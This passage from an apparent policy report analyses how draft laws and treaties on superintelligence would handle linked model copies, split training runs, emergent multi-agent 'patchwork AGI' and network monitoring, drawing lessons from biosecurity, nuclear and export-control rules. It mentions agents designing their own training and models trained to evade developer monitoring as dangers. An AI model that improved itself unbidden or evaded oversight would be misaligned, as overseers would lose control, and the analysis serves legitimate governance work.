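Of the four, only S. 5493 directly tests what the 1,000 copies can do together. Its definitions apply to a "system", and a court could easily treat linked copies as one system. If the group exceeded human performance in most domains or showed a single precursor trait, the company would break the law, even if each copy alone was harmless. The bill's temporary pause would presumably stop the company earlier, because the model's pre-training already exceeded 10²⁵ operations.

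The remedy under S. 5493 is less clear. Sanders and Casar say in their summary that the new department would "supervise the destruction of artificial superintelligence". Officials could disconnect the copies and delete the scaffolding, but anyone who still had the model could rebuild the group. Deleting the model too would destroy something that might have been legal on its own. The summary's phrase about systems that "can easily be modified" would resolve this by making the unlinked model illegal as well, but it would also outlaw any other model that someone could turn into a dangerous group with a weekend of programming.

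Whether a company violated a ban on self-improvement would depend on who did the work and what the agents did next. The company would have broken no rule if engineers designed the training and the scaffolding and the agents then searched for new antibiotics, but it probably would have if the agents designed their own next round of training. The same 1,000 copies could switch from searching for antibiotics to designing their own training in a few minutes.

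### Repeating the training ten times

If the company repeats the reinforcement learning ten times, each time starting from the latest version, it uses a total of 9 × 10²³ FLOP, nine times what MIRI's draft allows in a single post-training run.

The draft bans "any post-training run" above its limit but has no express rule for adding runs together. An inspector could argue that ten rounds of post-training are one run, because the definition covers any computational process that optimises a model's parameters and mentions repeated forms of training. The company could answer that each round had its own data, start date and approval. In practice, either government's inspector could refuse to approve the second round.

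That safeguard no longer applies if the company uses smaller runs. Eleven runs of 9.9 × 10²¹ FLOP together exceed the post-training limit, yet each is too small for the treaty to require a report. Sixteen H100s could finish all eleven in 80 days. The draft bans splitting up chip clusters to avoid its rules, but it doesn't ban splitting up training.

| Rule | One round of post-training | 1,000 linked copies | Are ten rounds added together? |
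|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Legal with approval, if the model predates the treaty | No specific limit | Not expressly |
| EU rule, original provider | Part of the same model | Duty to assess risks continues | Yes, but the model is already over the threshold |
| EU rule, outside firm | 0.3% of the original computation | No training to count | Unclear, and the total would be only 3% |
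| S. 5493 | Depends on the result, but the pause probably applies | Judged by what they can do together | Makes no difference to the capability test |
| Ban on self-improvement | Legal if people do the work | Legal unless they work on improving AI | Depends on who designs and starts each round |

An outside firm in Europe would need 112 rounds to pass one-third of the original computation, even if regulators added the rounds together. In California and New York, where the law does add them, the model's total would rise from 3 × 10²⁵ to 3.09 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the company would need 778 rounds to reach the threshold. Adding runs together therefore matters very little under thresholds meant for the largest pre-training runs, although it matters a great deal under MIRI's low limit.

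S. 5493 prohibits producing a forbidden capability whether that takes one round or ten, so the rounds don't need to be added together. Splitting the work to avoid the pause might also count as an attempt to circumvent it. Ten rounds designed by the model itself would be very close to what legislators want to stop with a ban on self-improvement. A company could try to avoid such a ban by having an engineer start each round by hand, so drafters would have to decide whether that is enough human involvement.

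### General intelligence from weaker agents

The company in the example linked its copies on purpose. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, a Google DeepMind paper, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) consider a case in which nobody intends the result. They argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI) may first appear in a network of agents, none of which has it alone, and they call this a patchwork AGI. They define AGI as a system able to perform any task that people routinely can, which is a lower standard than superintelligence.

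Tomašev and colleagues give the example of a financial report. One agent finds company filings, another extracts the figures, a third writes code to analyse trends, and a coordinator assigns the work and combines the results. Together they can produce a report that none of them could produce alone. Tomašev and colleagues expect such groups to spread because the most capable model is too expensive for most jobs, so businesses will buy cheaper specialists and software to direct work to them. Common protocols already let agents built by different companies exchange requests. As connecting agents becomes cheaper, the network could gain abilities gradually, or suddenly when somebody introduces a better coordinator. It might not need a coordinator at all if agents can find and hire one another.

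The paper offers this as a hypothesis and reports no experiment in which a network became generally intelligent. Its economic argument is plausible for routine work, where specialists are cheaper. But Kim's team found that groups of agents did worse than single agents on long chains of dependent steps. A plan to take power from governments would probably involve many such steps, so the results suggest a limit on what a network could do. Better coordinators might remove that weakness. The hypothesis also matters less if one company's model becomes generally capable first, which looks more likely now than when the paper appeared.

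Rules about single models are poorly suited to a patchwork, even if a patchwork is only a remote possibility. Every model in the network could pass its capability test and stay below every limit on training. There might also be nobody to prosecute. If forty companies each own a few agents, and the agents start working together through an open market, no company has developed the resulting system or intended to. Tomašev and colleagues call this the "problem of many hands". A recklessness standard wouldn't help much against a company that could see only its own agents.

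They suggest that regulators look for groups that routinely solve problems beyond any of their members, across many subjects. Monitors would also map which agents communicate and look for stable, closely connected clusters that act as a persistent "intelligence core". This requires records from the whole network. There may also be no clear moment when a patchwork system emerges. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) proposes a scheme for governing economies of agents, but acknowledges that the scheme can't yet do this kind of monitoring. It tracks individual agents and unusual dealings between pairs of them, but doesn't analyse the network as a whole.

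Tomašev and colleagues also think a network of agents might be easier to govern than a single large model. Agents that communicate through a market leave messages and payments that an overseer can read, whereas nobody can easily read what happens inside a large model. But this advantage depends on the agents using a supervised market and on their messages meaning what they appear to mean.

### Counting all the training together

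The simplest fix is to count all the training a model has ever received. MIRI's draft could give each existing model a single lifetime allowance of 10²³ FLOP for post-training. Ten rounds of 9 × 10²² FLOP each would then exceed the allowance during the second round, so developers could not avoid the limit by splitting the training into smaller runs.

The rules would have to track each copy's training history, because thousands of people may fine-tune the same open-weight model independently. They would also have to cover merging, in which a developer could train ten copies separately and then average their parameters with almost no further computation. The draft defines training as a process that optimises parameters through search or learning, and averaging arguably involves neither. A merged model should count the combined training computation of the models that went into it.

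The burden on ordinary users would mostly be record-keeping. A clinic that fine-tuned a model with 7 billion parameters on 10 million tokens of its own letters would use about 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. Reaching 10²³ FLOP would take nearly 240,000 such jobs, so there is little reason to make the clinic report anything. An exemption for runs below 10¹⁹ FLOP would cover the clinic, and anyone trying to exploit it to reach 10²³ FLOP would need more than 10,000 separate runs. The clinic might still need a certificate showing the history of the model it downloaded.

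Cumulative counting does little to limit distillation, which may involve very little new training. Aguirre's rule, which also counts the larger model's training, would bring Muennighoff's model under a strict cap. But it would also create a problem for anyone who trains on text from the internet, since AI systems now produce much of that text. Drafters would have to limit the rule to deliberate distillation, and regulators would then have to prove that it was deliberate. A company that buys access to a large model and uses its answers to train a cheap customer-service bot might have to give up the bot.

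### Testing the whole system

Officials could instead judge a model together with its tools, scaffolding and other agents, as S. 5493 already permits. This approach comes closest to measuring the danger itself and, unlike counting training, covers gains made without any training. But it is hard to decide where a system ends. Even a laboratory that tests the scaffolding it sells can't test everything its customers will build next year.

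Safeguards like those Tomašev and colleagues propose would ease this difficulty. Each agent would have a permanent identity tied to a legal owner, its actions would go into a record that nobody can alter, and automatic limits would slow or isolate a group of agents whose abilities suddenly rose. An agent's payments and messages would need human approval before taking effect outside the network.

Under these measures, an accountancy firm that used four agents to write financial reports would have to register the agents, store their exchanges about clients' accounts and perhaps repeat a safety test whenever it replaced a tool. If a person had to approve each outside action, the firm would lose much of the time it had hoped to save. Tomašev and colleagues warn that safety checks could also make careful agents slower and more expensive than careless ones, which would push customers towards the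 careless ones.

A size limit would avoid most of these burdens. A law could require tests only when one operator links more than, say, 100 agents or lets them work unattended for more than a week. That would exempt the accountancy firm but still cover the company with 1,000 copies. It would also exempt a patchwork formed by many small operators, so it would work mainly against deliberate projects.

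### Limiting inference

The remaining option is to limit how much computation a system may use while it runs. Aguirre would start with a cap of 10²⁰ FLOP per second. Suppose each of the 1,000 copies uses 100 billion parameters for each token and writes 100 tokens a second. At two operations per parameter, each copy needs about 2 × 10¹³ FLOP per second, and all 1,000 together need about 2 × 10¹⁶. The company could link five million copies before it reached Aguirre's cap.

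A cap low enough to stop 1,000 copies would also stop most commercial AI services, which answer far more than 1,000 people at once. Drafters would therefore have to distinguish agents that work together from agents that serve unrelated customers. The limits on connections in Article VII can't make this distinction. Training needs very fast links between chips, but agents can cooperate by sending text. If each copy sent everything it wrote to a coordinator, all 1,000 together would send about 3 megabits a second, less than many home internet connections carry.

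A limit on each task would be more precise. The law could require a licence for any job that used more than a set amount of inference. This would not affect people who ask a chatbot for a recipe, but it might affect a doctor who wanted a model to spend an hour on a difficult diagnosis, or a small software company that left agents running overnight to look for security flaws. Larger firms would find it easier to pay for licences. Operators could also evade the limit by stopping a job, saving the agents' notes and starting again under another account.

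To catch that, providers would have to compare the contents of different customers' requests and look for parts of the same project. AI companies already monitor conversations for attempts to make biological weapons, so some of the tools exist. But comparing requests this way would open a doctor's notes and a company's unreleased code to routine inspection, even when nobody had asked the model for anything dangerous.

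## What controls on biological and nuclear research show

Most proposals for restricting AI research would have people judge a project before anyone knows its result. Biologists who work on dangerous pathogens have had to do this for more than a decade, and American nuclear scientists have worked under a secrecy law since 1946. Some of the rules in these fields made clear whether researchers could go ahead, and others left them unsure.

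### Two bird flu papers

In 2011 two teams of virologists altered H5N1, a bird flu virus that often kills the people it infects, so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. The US government had paid for the work to help prepare for a flu pandemic. Officials asked whether the work was too dangerous only when the teams tried to publish it.

A board of government advisers first recommended leaving some details out of the papers. According to Undark's *The Long, Contentious Battle to Regulate Gain-of-Function Work* (2024), the board met again in early 2012 to choose between publishing everything and publishing nothing, and voted to publish both papers. Michael Imperiale, one of the members, remembers wondering afterwards what would happen if they were wrong. A vote against publication would have kept the method out of print, but the altered viruses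 had already been made.

*Regulating Dangerous Research* (Yandell) reports that H5N1 researchers voluntarily halted their work until January 2013 while officials wrote new rules. The government had issued a broader policy in March 2012, the same month as the board's vote. *New Policy on Mitigating Risks of Bio Research* (Aftergood, 2012) describes its list of 15 agents and toxins and its extra review for experiments that would make one of them deadlier or more transmissible. A researcher could immediately check whether her microbe was on the list, but to apply the rest of the rule she had to predict what her experiment would do.

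The government has redrawn this boundary four times since then.

| Rule | Work covered | Test | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 policy | 15 listed agents and toxins | Seven kinds of experiment, such as raising transmissibility | Review, and possibly secrecy or loss of funding |
| 2014 pause | Influenza, SARS and MERS viruses | Anticipated to make the virus more transmissible or harmful | Funding pause |
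| 2017 framework | Pathogens likely to cause a pandemic | "Reasonably anticipated" to create, transfer or use an enhanced one | Review by the health department |
| 2024 policy | More agents and more experiments | "Reasonably anticipated", with a definition | Review |
| 2026 policy | Any biological agent | Seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of one of seven outcomes | No federal funding |

### What counts as "reasonably anticipated"

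Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger traits. Many such experiments are harmless, and the argument is over those that make pathogens more dangerous. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, identified 21 projects that fell under the 2014 pause, according to GAO, which audits federal programmes for Congress. Undark reported that some of the influenza projects later turned out to be low-risk. Andrew Pekosz of Johns Hopkins University had to stop all his laboratory work on seasonal flu, although he had not proposed to create a new virus.

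The 2017 framework replaced the pause with case-by-case review. It applied to proposals that officials "reasonably anticipated" would involve an enhanced pathogen that could spread uncontrollably and kill or sicken many people. By September 2022, funding agencies had referred three proposals for review. That may be about right, since Imperiale thinks only a handful of American laboratories do such work. But the agencies had no agreed standard for "reasonably anticipated", so outsiders couldn't tell whether they had missed any. GAO asked the health department in 2023 to standardise its terms. The department had not done so by December 2025, according to GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026).

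One disputed case during the pause involved EcoHealth Alliance, an American non-profit that used NIH money to study bat coronaviruses with the Wuhan Institute of Virology. In May 2016 it reported that its Chinese partners had already built hybrid viruses, and it proposed testing how well the viruses infected cells and animals. NIH managers referred the plan to a committee that decided what counted as gain-of-function research, and the committee let it proceed, according to *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show*, by U.S. Right to Know, a group that campaigns against such work.

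The grant did include a numerical limit, requiring EcoHealth to report immediately if a virus showed more than "one log growth", a tenfold increase, according to the House Oversight Committee's *New Select Subcommittee Report Recommends EcoHealth Alliance President Debarred and Criminally Investigated*. In 2018 or 2019, mice infected with one hybrid unexpectedly became sicker than mice infected with a natural virus. According to The Intercept (2023), the health department's inspector general found that EcoHealth should have told NIH at once, but partly blamed NIH's limited guidance. EcoHealth disputed whether the experiment had shown enhanced growth, according to HHS OIG's *The National Institutes of Health and EcoHealth Alliance Did Not Effectively Monitor*. NIH says the viruses involved were too distantly related to the Covid-19 virus to have caused the pandemic.

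A numerical boundary needs a measurement procedure as well as a number. A tenfold limit on viral growth is less exact than a limit on FLOP, because the growth measured in a mouse depends on which organ the researchers sample and on which day. The House committee also explains the limit as a virus becoming ten times more infectious, which is a different property.

In another case, it was unclear which virus the new one should be compared with. In 2021 a team found a region of the Covid-19 virus that tended to mutate as the virus evolved, and put those mutations into a weakened version of the original strain. The resulting virus made animals sicker than the weakened virus did, but replicated less well than the original strain. It had therefore gained function compared with the weakened virus but not with the original strain.

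In February 2022 the team asked NIH to fund research into why the mutations had this effect. NIH sent the proposal for special review over the team's objections. The researchers had no template for the documents and spent hundreds of hours on them. In July 2024 the reviewers rejected the proposal, partly because so much time had passed that the results might no longer be useful. One of the scientists told Undark anonymously that people in the field "have no idea what's allowed and what's not".

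Uncertainty also deters legal work. In 2017 university safety officers brought the police to Seema Lakdawala's laboratory in Pittsburgh to confiscate flu viruses they believed were on a federal list of dangerous agents. The viruses had been weakened to make them safer, and by her account the university eventually acknowledged that they were not dangerous. By then the FBI had called her and she had hired a lawyer. She now avoids experiments that might bring that kind of attention.

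### The policy now in force

The 2024 policy counted an outcome as "reasonably anticipated" if relevant experts would expect it with a "non-trivial likelihood", but not if they thought it technically possible but highly unlikely. The policy also covered more experiments than before, though Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) noted that it was narrower than an earlier proposal. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who had long called for stricter rules, gave it an A minus and said it was much clearer than the old guidance, according to Zimmer and Mueller (2024).

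President Trump ordered a replacement on 5 May 2025, the day before the policy was due to take effect. His executive order also suspended federal funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research in the meantime. NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025) told researchers to look for such work in their own laboratories before the government had issued guidance on how to recognise it.

NIH then suspended more than 40 projects. Treatment Action Group (2025), which campaigns for research on HIV and tuberculosis, counted at least 22 on tuberculosis, a disease that spreads slowly and responds to antibiotics. Twelve of these fell under a clause about making a microbe resistant to treatment. But laboratories usually have to work with bacteria that survive a drug to learn which genes help them do so.

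NIH's own experts had considered nearly a dozen of the tuberculosis studies safe, but its leadership overruled them because it wanted a wider set of projects than those the experts judged to meet the definition. OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause* reproduces a statement in which NIH said it had asked staff for every project that could "potentially" meet the definition, and that they had "inappropriately" decided which ones did.

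The policy now in force is the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July 2026. It bars federal funding for research that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of these outcomes, if the result could seriously harm society:

- making a biological agent more harmful
- disrupting immunity or the effect of a vaccine
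- making the agent resist treatment or escape detection
- making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread
- changing which species or tissues it infects
- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it
- creating or recreating an extinct or eradicated agent

Research that would only "potentially" have one of these results needs review by a new independent board, which should normally answer within 90 days. The policy defines this potential by reusing the 2024 wording about non-trivial likelihood, but it does not define "substantial risk". A scientist who puts the chance of a more transmissible virus at 5% therefore has to guess whether her project is banned or only needs review.

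ASPR (2026), the health department's preparedness office, calls the policy "a single, clear standard". ASM (2026), a society of microbiologists, finds the difference between dangerous and potentially dangerous research "ambiguous as written". Lipsitch is less happy than he was in 2024. *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (Reardon, 2026) quotes him as saying that the possible ways of applying the policy "range from too permissive to too restrictive".

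The policy handles surprises better than its predecessors did. If an experiment unexpectedly seems to meet the definition, the lead scientist must stop immediately and notify the funder within 24 hours. This rule is workable because people find it easier to recognise a result than to forecast one. But a scientist who fails to recognise a dangerous result can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years, which is harsh when experts disagree about what qualifies.

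The projects were to stay suspended until NIH had written its guidance and the board existed, according to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). Some study antibodies and don't use pathogens directly, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese translation of a report in *Science*.

### An organism that nobody has built

Biologists are also debating how to prevent mirror bacteria, which do not exist yet. Many biological molecules could take either of two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, but living things build their proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids and their DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms.

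In December 2024 Kate Adamala and 37 colleagues published a warning in *Science*, *Confronting risks of mirror life*. The immune system recognises invaders partly by the shapes of their molecules, so it might miss much of a mirror infection. The viruses that kill ordinary bacteria probably couldn't attack mirror ones. A mirror bacterium that escaped might therefore spread through people, animals and plants with little to stop it. Much of the food around it would have the wrong handedness, but Adamala's group argued that it wouldn't necessarily starve, because some nutrients have no handedness and ordinary bacteria can live on them.

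The group thought that building such a bacterium would take at least a decade. It recommended that governments not permit research aimed at creating one, and that funders not pay for it. Adamala had been working towards a mirror cell herself and stopped. The group did not want to end research on individual mirror molecules, which could serve as long-lasting drugs because the body breaks them down slowly.

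Deciding what to do about the work in between is much harder. A ribosome is the part of a cell that makes proteins. A mirror ribosome would let chemists produce mirror proteins for medicine far more easily, but it would also be one of the hardest parts of a mirror bacterium to obtain. In 2022 Yuan Xu and Ting Zhu, at Westlake University in China, made mirror versions of a bacterial ribosome's three RNA strands. A complete mirror ribosome would also need more than fifty mirror proteins.

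A ban that began at the finished cell would let laboratories make and publish every part, and somebody less careful could then assemble them. Starting the ban at the ribosome would stop useful chemistry long before anyone was close to making a living organism. Huxiu reports that some scientists think any ban would be premature.

A footnote in the 2026 policy counts the "creation of mirror organisms" as making an agent more harmful. A chemist who makes a mirror ribosome has not created an organism, but the policy also covers research that "seeks" the forbidden outcome, so she might worry if her grant application mentioned synthetic cells as a distant goal.

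Limits on mirror-life research are easier to draft than limits on superintelligence research. Chemists can test the handedness of a molecule, so they could determine whether a finished cell was a mirror cell. They also know several of the parts such a cell would need. Nobody has a comparable list of parts for superintelligence, and a model can cross a capability threshold without its developers adding any identifiable component.

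### Banning a purpose or listing activities

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, separates permitted from prohibited work by its purpose. Countries may not develop, produce or keep biological agents "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes. The wording covers agents that nobody had imagined in the 1970s, including a mirror bacterium built as a weapon. It also allows a vaccine researcher to grow anthrax, but an inspector who looked at her cultures would have to infer her purpose.

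Officials who know all the facts about a project can still disagree about its purpose. Judith Miller, Stephen Engelberg and William Broad reported in *The New York Times* in September 2001 that the CIA had built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomb to learn how it worked. Some American officials thought the project was legitimate defence, and others thought it broke the Biological Weapons Convention.

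The Soviet Union broke the Biological Weapons Convention on an enormous scale, expanding its weapons programme in the 1970s partly through Biopreparat, an organisation presented as a civilian biotechnology enterprise. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and the authorities blamed contaminated meat. Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, described the programme after defecting to Britain in 1989, and President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged it in 1992. Clearer wording in the treaty would not have helped, because the people in charge knew they were making weapons. The treaty gave nobody the power to make routine inspections.

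The negotiators of the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran used a list instead. Section T of the agreement's Annex I named four activities that Iran would not engage in:

- designing, developing, acquiring or using computer models to simulate nuclear explosive devices
- work on systems that detonate explosives at several points at once, if suitable for a nuclear device
- work on certain high-speed and X-ray cameras for studying explosions, if suitable for developing one
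- work on neutron sources driven by explosives, or on specialised materials for them

A commission of the parties could approve the detonation systems and cameras for monitored, non-nuclear uses. An Iranian engineer who wanted a fast camera to study mining explosives would have known he needed permission and whom to ask. The words "suitable for" left some room for argument, but far less than a ban on work with a military purpose would have. The list also covered work that needs no uranium, so Iran could have violated it long before it had material for a bomb.

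An activity can be clearly listed and still be hard to detect. A simulation run on an ordinary computer, for example, leaves little for an inspector to find. In 2017 Yukiya Amano, then head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, said that the agency had limited tools for checking compliance with Section T. Russia disputed that the agency had any authority to check it. The United States left the agreement the following year, so the list was tested only briefly.

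Five of the governments that negotiated with Iran had built nuclear weapons, so they knew which steps toward a weapon the agreement should name. The International Atomic Energy Agency had also published evidence in 2011 of earlier Iranian work on several of those steps. The drafters of a superintelligence treaty would have no such history. They could list activities that already look dangerous, such as training a model to evade its developer's monitoring, but they might leave out the step that mattered most. A ban based on purpose would cover routes the drafters had not foreseen, but companies would say their purpose was curing disease, and many of their employees would sincerely believe it.

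Each method makes up for a weakness in the other, so a treaty could state a broad purpose that covers new inventions and add a list of what researchers must not do today. Scher and colleagues in effect combine the two in their draft, but a researcher can more easily tell whether she is building a neutron source than whether her optimiser will "materially advance" progress towards superintelligence.

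### Secret from the moment of creation

The US Atomic Energy Act restricts information by subject. "Restricted data" includes all data about the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (mainly plutonium and enriched uranium), and the use of that material to produce energy, unless the government has declassified the data. Most American secrets become secret when an official classifies them, but restricted data is secret from the moment somebody creates it, even if that person has no government funding and has never seen a classified document.

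The US government has applied the law to private inventions. In 2001 it classified parts of an Australian company's method for enriching uranium with lasers. The company, Silex Systems, could continue the work, but under government security rules.

A physicist knows that a new bomb design counts as restricted data, but she may not know whether work closer to the boundary does. The definition is so broad that the boundary depends in practice on what the government has declassified, and some of the guides that explain this are classified. The Act partly protects people who make honest mistakes. To convict someone of disclosing restricted data, prosecutors must show that the person intended to harm the United States or help a foreign country, or had reason to believe that the disclosure would do either. In the *Progressive* case of 1979, a court faced the separate question of whether the government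 can also stop publication in advance.

The need for nuclear material has probably been a bigger barrier to building a bomb than secrecy. In the 1960s the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory in California hired a few young physicists with no weapons experience and asked them to design a nuclear bomb from public information. They produced a credible design within about three years. To build it, they would still have needed plutonium, which takes a reactor and a chemical plant to make.

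Someone who learns a secret AI method faces a lower barrier to using it. A company with its own data centre could use a stolen method at full scale the same week. Officials would also be starting late, because AI researchers have published the basis of today's models for years, whereas in 1946 the government held most of the important knowledge about nuclear weapons.

### Using these methods on AI research

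Naming specific experiments is the most promising of these methods to copy. For example, an engineer would know how to follow a rule that no AI agent may start a training run for its successor without a person's written approval. Such a rule would resemble Section T more than the seven outcomes in the 2026 policy. Officials could add to the list as they learned of new dangers, though they would sometimes learn of them too late.

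Drafters who restrict outcomes should specify the baseline for measuring them, which the dispute over the weakened Covid-19 virus lacked. Suppose a technique doubles a small model's score on a programming test but leaves it far behind models that anyone can download. The gain is large relative to the original model but adds nothing to what is already available. A law could count only improvements that take a system beyond the best open-weight model. The exempt range would then grow whenever somebody released a stronger open-weight model, so the law would also need a fixed upper limit.

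Advance review could tell AI researchers whether their work was permitted, as long as reviewers answered quickly. Even the 90 days in the 2026 policy would be a long time in AI. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* puts algorithmic progress at sixfold a year, which means the computation needed for a given result falls by about 36% in 90 days. A 29-month review, like the one for the Covid-19 proposal, would outlast several generations of models. The 2017 framework produced three referrals in roughly its first five years, while AI laboratories run far more experiments than a board could review. Reviewers would have to approve programmes of work rather than individual experiments, and rely on researchers' duty to stop work and report surprises.

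Biologists obey these policies mainly because the government pays for their work. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity* notes that federal policy generally doesn't cover privately funded research. The 2025 order called for a strategy on such research within 180 days, according to PolicyRisk. The 2026 policy still leaves the subject to a working group and says that stopping all dangerous research would require a new statute. It puts some pressure on private projects by requiring any institution that receives federal life sciences money to assess all its research in the field, whoever funds it.

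A similar condition would work for university AI laboratories and perhaps for companies that want government contracts. But private investors pay for the most advanced AI research, and a company that thought it was close to superintelligence would be unlikely to give up the project to keep a federal contract. So Congress would need to regulate the work directly, as S. 5493 would.

The 2026 policy also exempts purely computational research, even when it produces designs for new biological agents, unless a foreign entity of concern is involved. The exemption makes some sense in biology, because a design can't infect anyone until somebody builds it. AI research has no equivalent step between the design and the dangerous object, because once a training run has finished, the developer has a working system and can copy it.

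Another difficulty is that AI researchers with different purposes want the same improvements. Few people outside virology want a flu virus that spreads better between mammals, so a ban on making one affects a small number of laboratories. But nearly everyone who works on AI wants models that learn faster from less data, including teams building medical assistants and teams trying to make models more honest. The clause that halted the tuberculosis studies covered a routine technique because it specified an outcome that ordinary research also produces. A ban on making AI more capable would cover most of the field for the same reason.

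## Export-control definitions and the freedom to publish

American export law has restricted knowledge as well as goods for decades, and its definitions are much more exact than "materially advance". It also exempts almost everything that scientists publish. Drafters of a ban on AI research could borrow the definitions, but they would have to decide whether to borrow the exemption too. A dangerous method could then spread as soon as somebody posted it online, but if drafters left the exemption out, opponents would almost certainly challenge the ban under the First Amendment's protection of speech.

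### How export law defines technology

The main rules are the Export Administration Regulations, administered by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which cover goods, software and "technology". *Technology Definitions*, from DTSA, a Pentagon agency that works on export controls, defines technology as information necessary for the development, production or use of an item, or for related work such as installing or repairing it. The information can take any form, including a blueprint, a formula, a spoken remark or what a visitor learns by looking at a machine.

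SLAC's *Export Controlled Technology*, a guide from an American national laboratory, defines development as every stage before serial production, including design research. Production covers engineering, manufacture, assembly, testing and quality assurance. This distinction suits aircraft engines better than AI. A training run is both the last stage of a model's development and most of its production, since anyone who has the parameters can copy them in minutes or hours.

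Information does not need a licence just because it meets this definition. Under the rule in the University of Washington's *General Technology Note*, the controls apply to technology "required" for items on Commerce's control list. Technology is "required" only if it is peculiarly responsible for the performance or function that puts the item on the list. If the list names chips above a certain speed, the controls cover the circuit design that gets a chip past that speed, but not the instructions for packing it in a box.

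An exporter starts from a listed item and checks whether a technology is required to build it. Under Article VIII of MIRI's draft treaty, a researcher would have to judge whether a method brings AI closer to a system nobody has built. The treaty could follow export controls by listing models trained with more than a certain amount of compute and restricting only the methods required to build them. But if the threshold were 10²⁴ FLOP, a method that achieved the same results with 10²³ FLOP might escape restriction, because it wouldn't be required to build any listed model.

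### What counts as published

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* treats unclassified technology or software as published once the public can get it and share it without restriction, for example through a library, an open conference or a website. Researchers can also send an unpublished manuscript to foreign co-authors and journal editors if they intend to make it public once a journal accepts it. Earlier official guidance, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), was stricter. A doctoral thesis might not count as publicly available unless the university library kept it somewhere like the open stacks, with a catalogue entry.

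The regulations also do not cover the results of fundamental research that the researchers intend to publish. Fundamental research is work in science, engineering or mathematics whose results people ordinarily publish and share widely, and on which the researchers have accepted no commercial or security restrictions. The bureau says in its *Deemed Exports FAQs* that the intention to publish is enough, even if every journal rejects the paper.

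Fundamental research can be as practical as the researchers like. A company scientist's work on a better optimiser can qualify if her employer lets her publish it, but results the employer decides to keep secret come under the regulations. The exclusion still applies if a sponsor briefly checks a paper to protect its patent rights or its own confidential information. It also applies if researchers voluntarily submit to government review and release only what the review allows.

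If a university team and a company team discover the same training method in the same week, and only the university publishes, the company's notes remain subject to the regulations until the university's paper appears. After that, the method is public, although any extra know-how in the company's notes isn't.

The freedom to publish has two exceptions, both for files that a machine can act on directly. Encryption software may remain under export control even after publication, unless its source code is public and meets certain conditions. Files that a 3D printer or machine tool can use to make a gun or its frame also remain under control when somebody posts them online. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Control of Firearms, Guns, Ammunition and Related Articles* (2021) announced that Commerce was taking over export controls on certain gun-related software and technology after a court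 injunction ended. A drafter who wanted to treat model parameters differently from papers could start with these exceptions.

### Telling a colleague can be an export

Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export*, releasing technology to a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export, which lawyers call a deemed export. The rule also covers source code, which programmers can read, but not object code, the translated version that a computer runs. Boston College's *Key Definitions* lists demonstrations, oral briefings and site visits among the ways a deemed export can happen. The regulations treat the release as an export to the country where the recipient most recently became a citizen or permanent resident. Permanent residents of the United States don't count as foreign persons.

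Suppose an engineer in California explains an unpublished way of designing faster AI chips to a colleague from Shanghai who is there on a work visa. She may have exported it to China, even though the conversation took place in the United States. But if her company had first published the explanation on its website, neither the publication nor the conversation would have needed a licence, even though anyone, including the Chinese army, could read it.

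Exempting published information makes some sense for export controls, because a company rarely gives a valuable secret to all its competitors just to avoid applying for a licence. But supporters of a ban on superintelligence want to stop Americans as well as foreigners from using a dangerous method, so they would see publication as the worst outcome.

| Material | If it is private | If it is public |
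|---|---|---|
| Paper on a better training method | Technology, but it usually needs a licence only if a listed item requires the method | Outside the regulations |
| Training code | Software, and showing the source code to a foreign colleague is an export | Outside, apart from the exceptions for encryption and guns |
| Model parameters | Within the regulations, but they need their own list entry for a specific control | Outside |
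| Advice to a foreign colleague | Technology in spoken form, and a deemed export | Outside if it only repeats published work or a catalogue course |

Advice to another American is not an export. But the regulations also restrict some activities of US citizens and companies anywhere in the world, including those related to the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Congress could add work on superintelligence to that list. Officials could then regulate a consultant's help to a foreign laboratory without first deciding whether each piece of advice was controlled technology.

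### The attempt to control model parameters

The Biden administration made the only attempt so far to put model parameters on the export-control list. Its AI Diffusion rule of January 2025 created entry 4E091. Under the numbering in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Definitions of Terms*, the 4 stands for computers and the E for technology, so officials treated parameters as information, not software. A company would have needed a licence to export the parameters of a closed model, one whose developer keeps them private, if training had taken at least 10²⁶ operations. The rule made exceptions for companies based in closely allied countries. For most other destinations, officials would have refused licences by default.

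Open-weight models were exempt. Closed models of any size were also exempt if they were weaker than the best open-weight model, since foreigners could already download something better. The count of operations included both pre-training and fine-tuning. A company that privately fine-tuned an open-weight model would have needed a licence only after adding a large amount of its own training.

This made the control easy to understand but left an obvious loophole. A developer that couldn't get permission to sell a model's parameters to one company in Dubai could have published them for everybody. Few companies would give away a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars, but a government that wanted the technology to spread might pay a company to do it.

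On 13 May 2025, two days before most of the rule's requirements were due to apply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime. Officials complained that the rule would burden companies and offend countries placed in a lower tier. The threshold would soon have become less useful anyway, because most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 fell below it, as the company's Jared Kaplan has disclosed.

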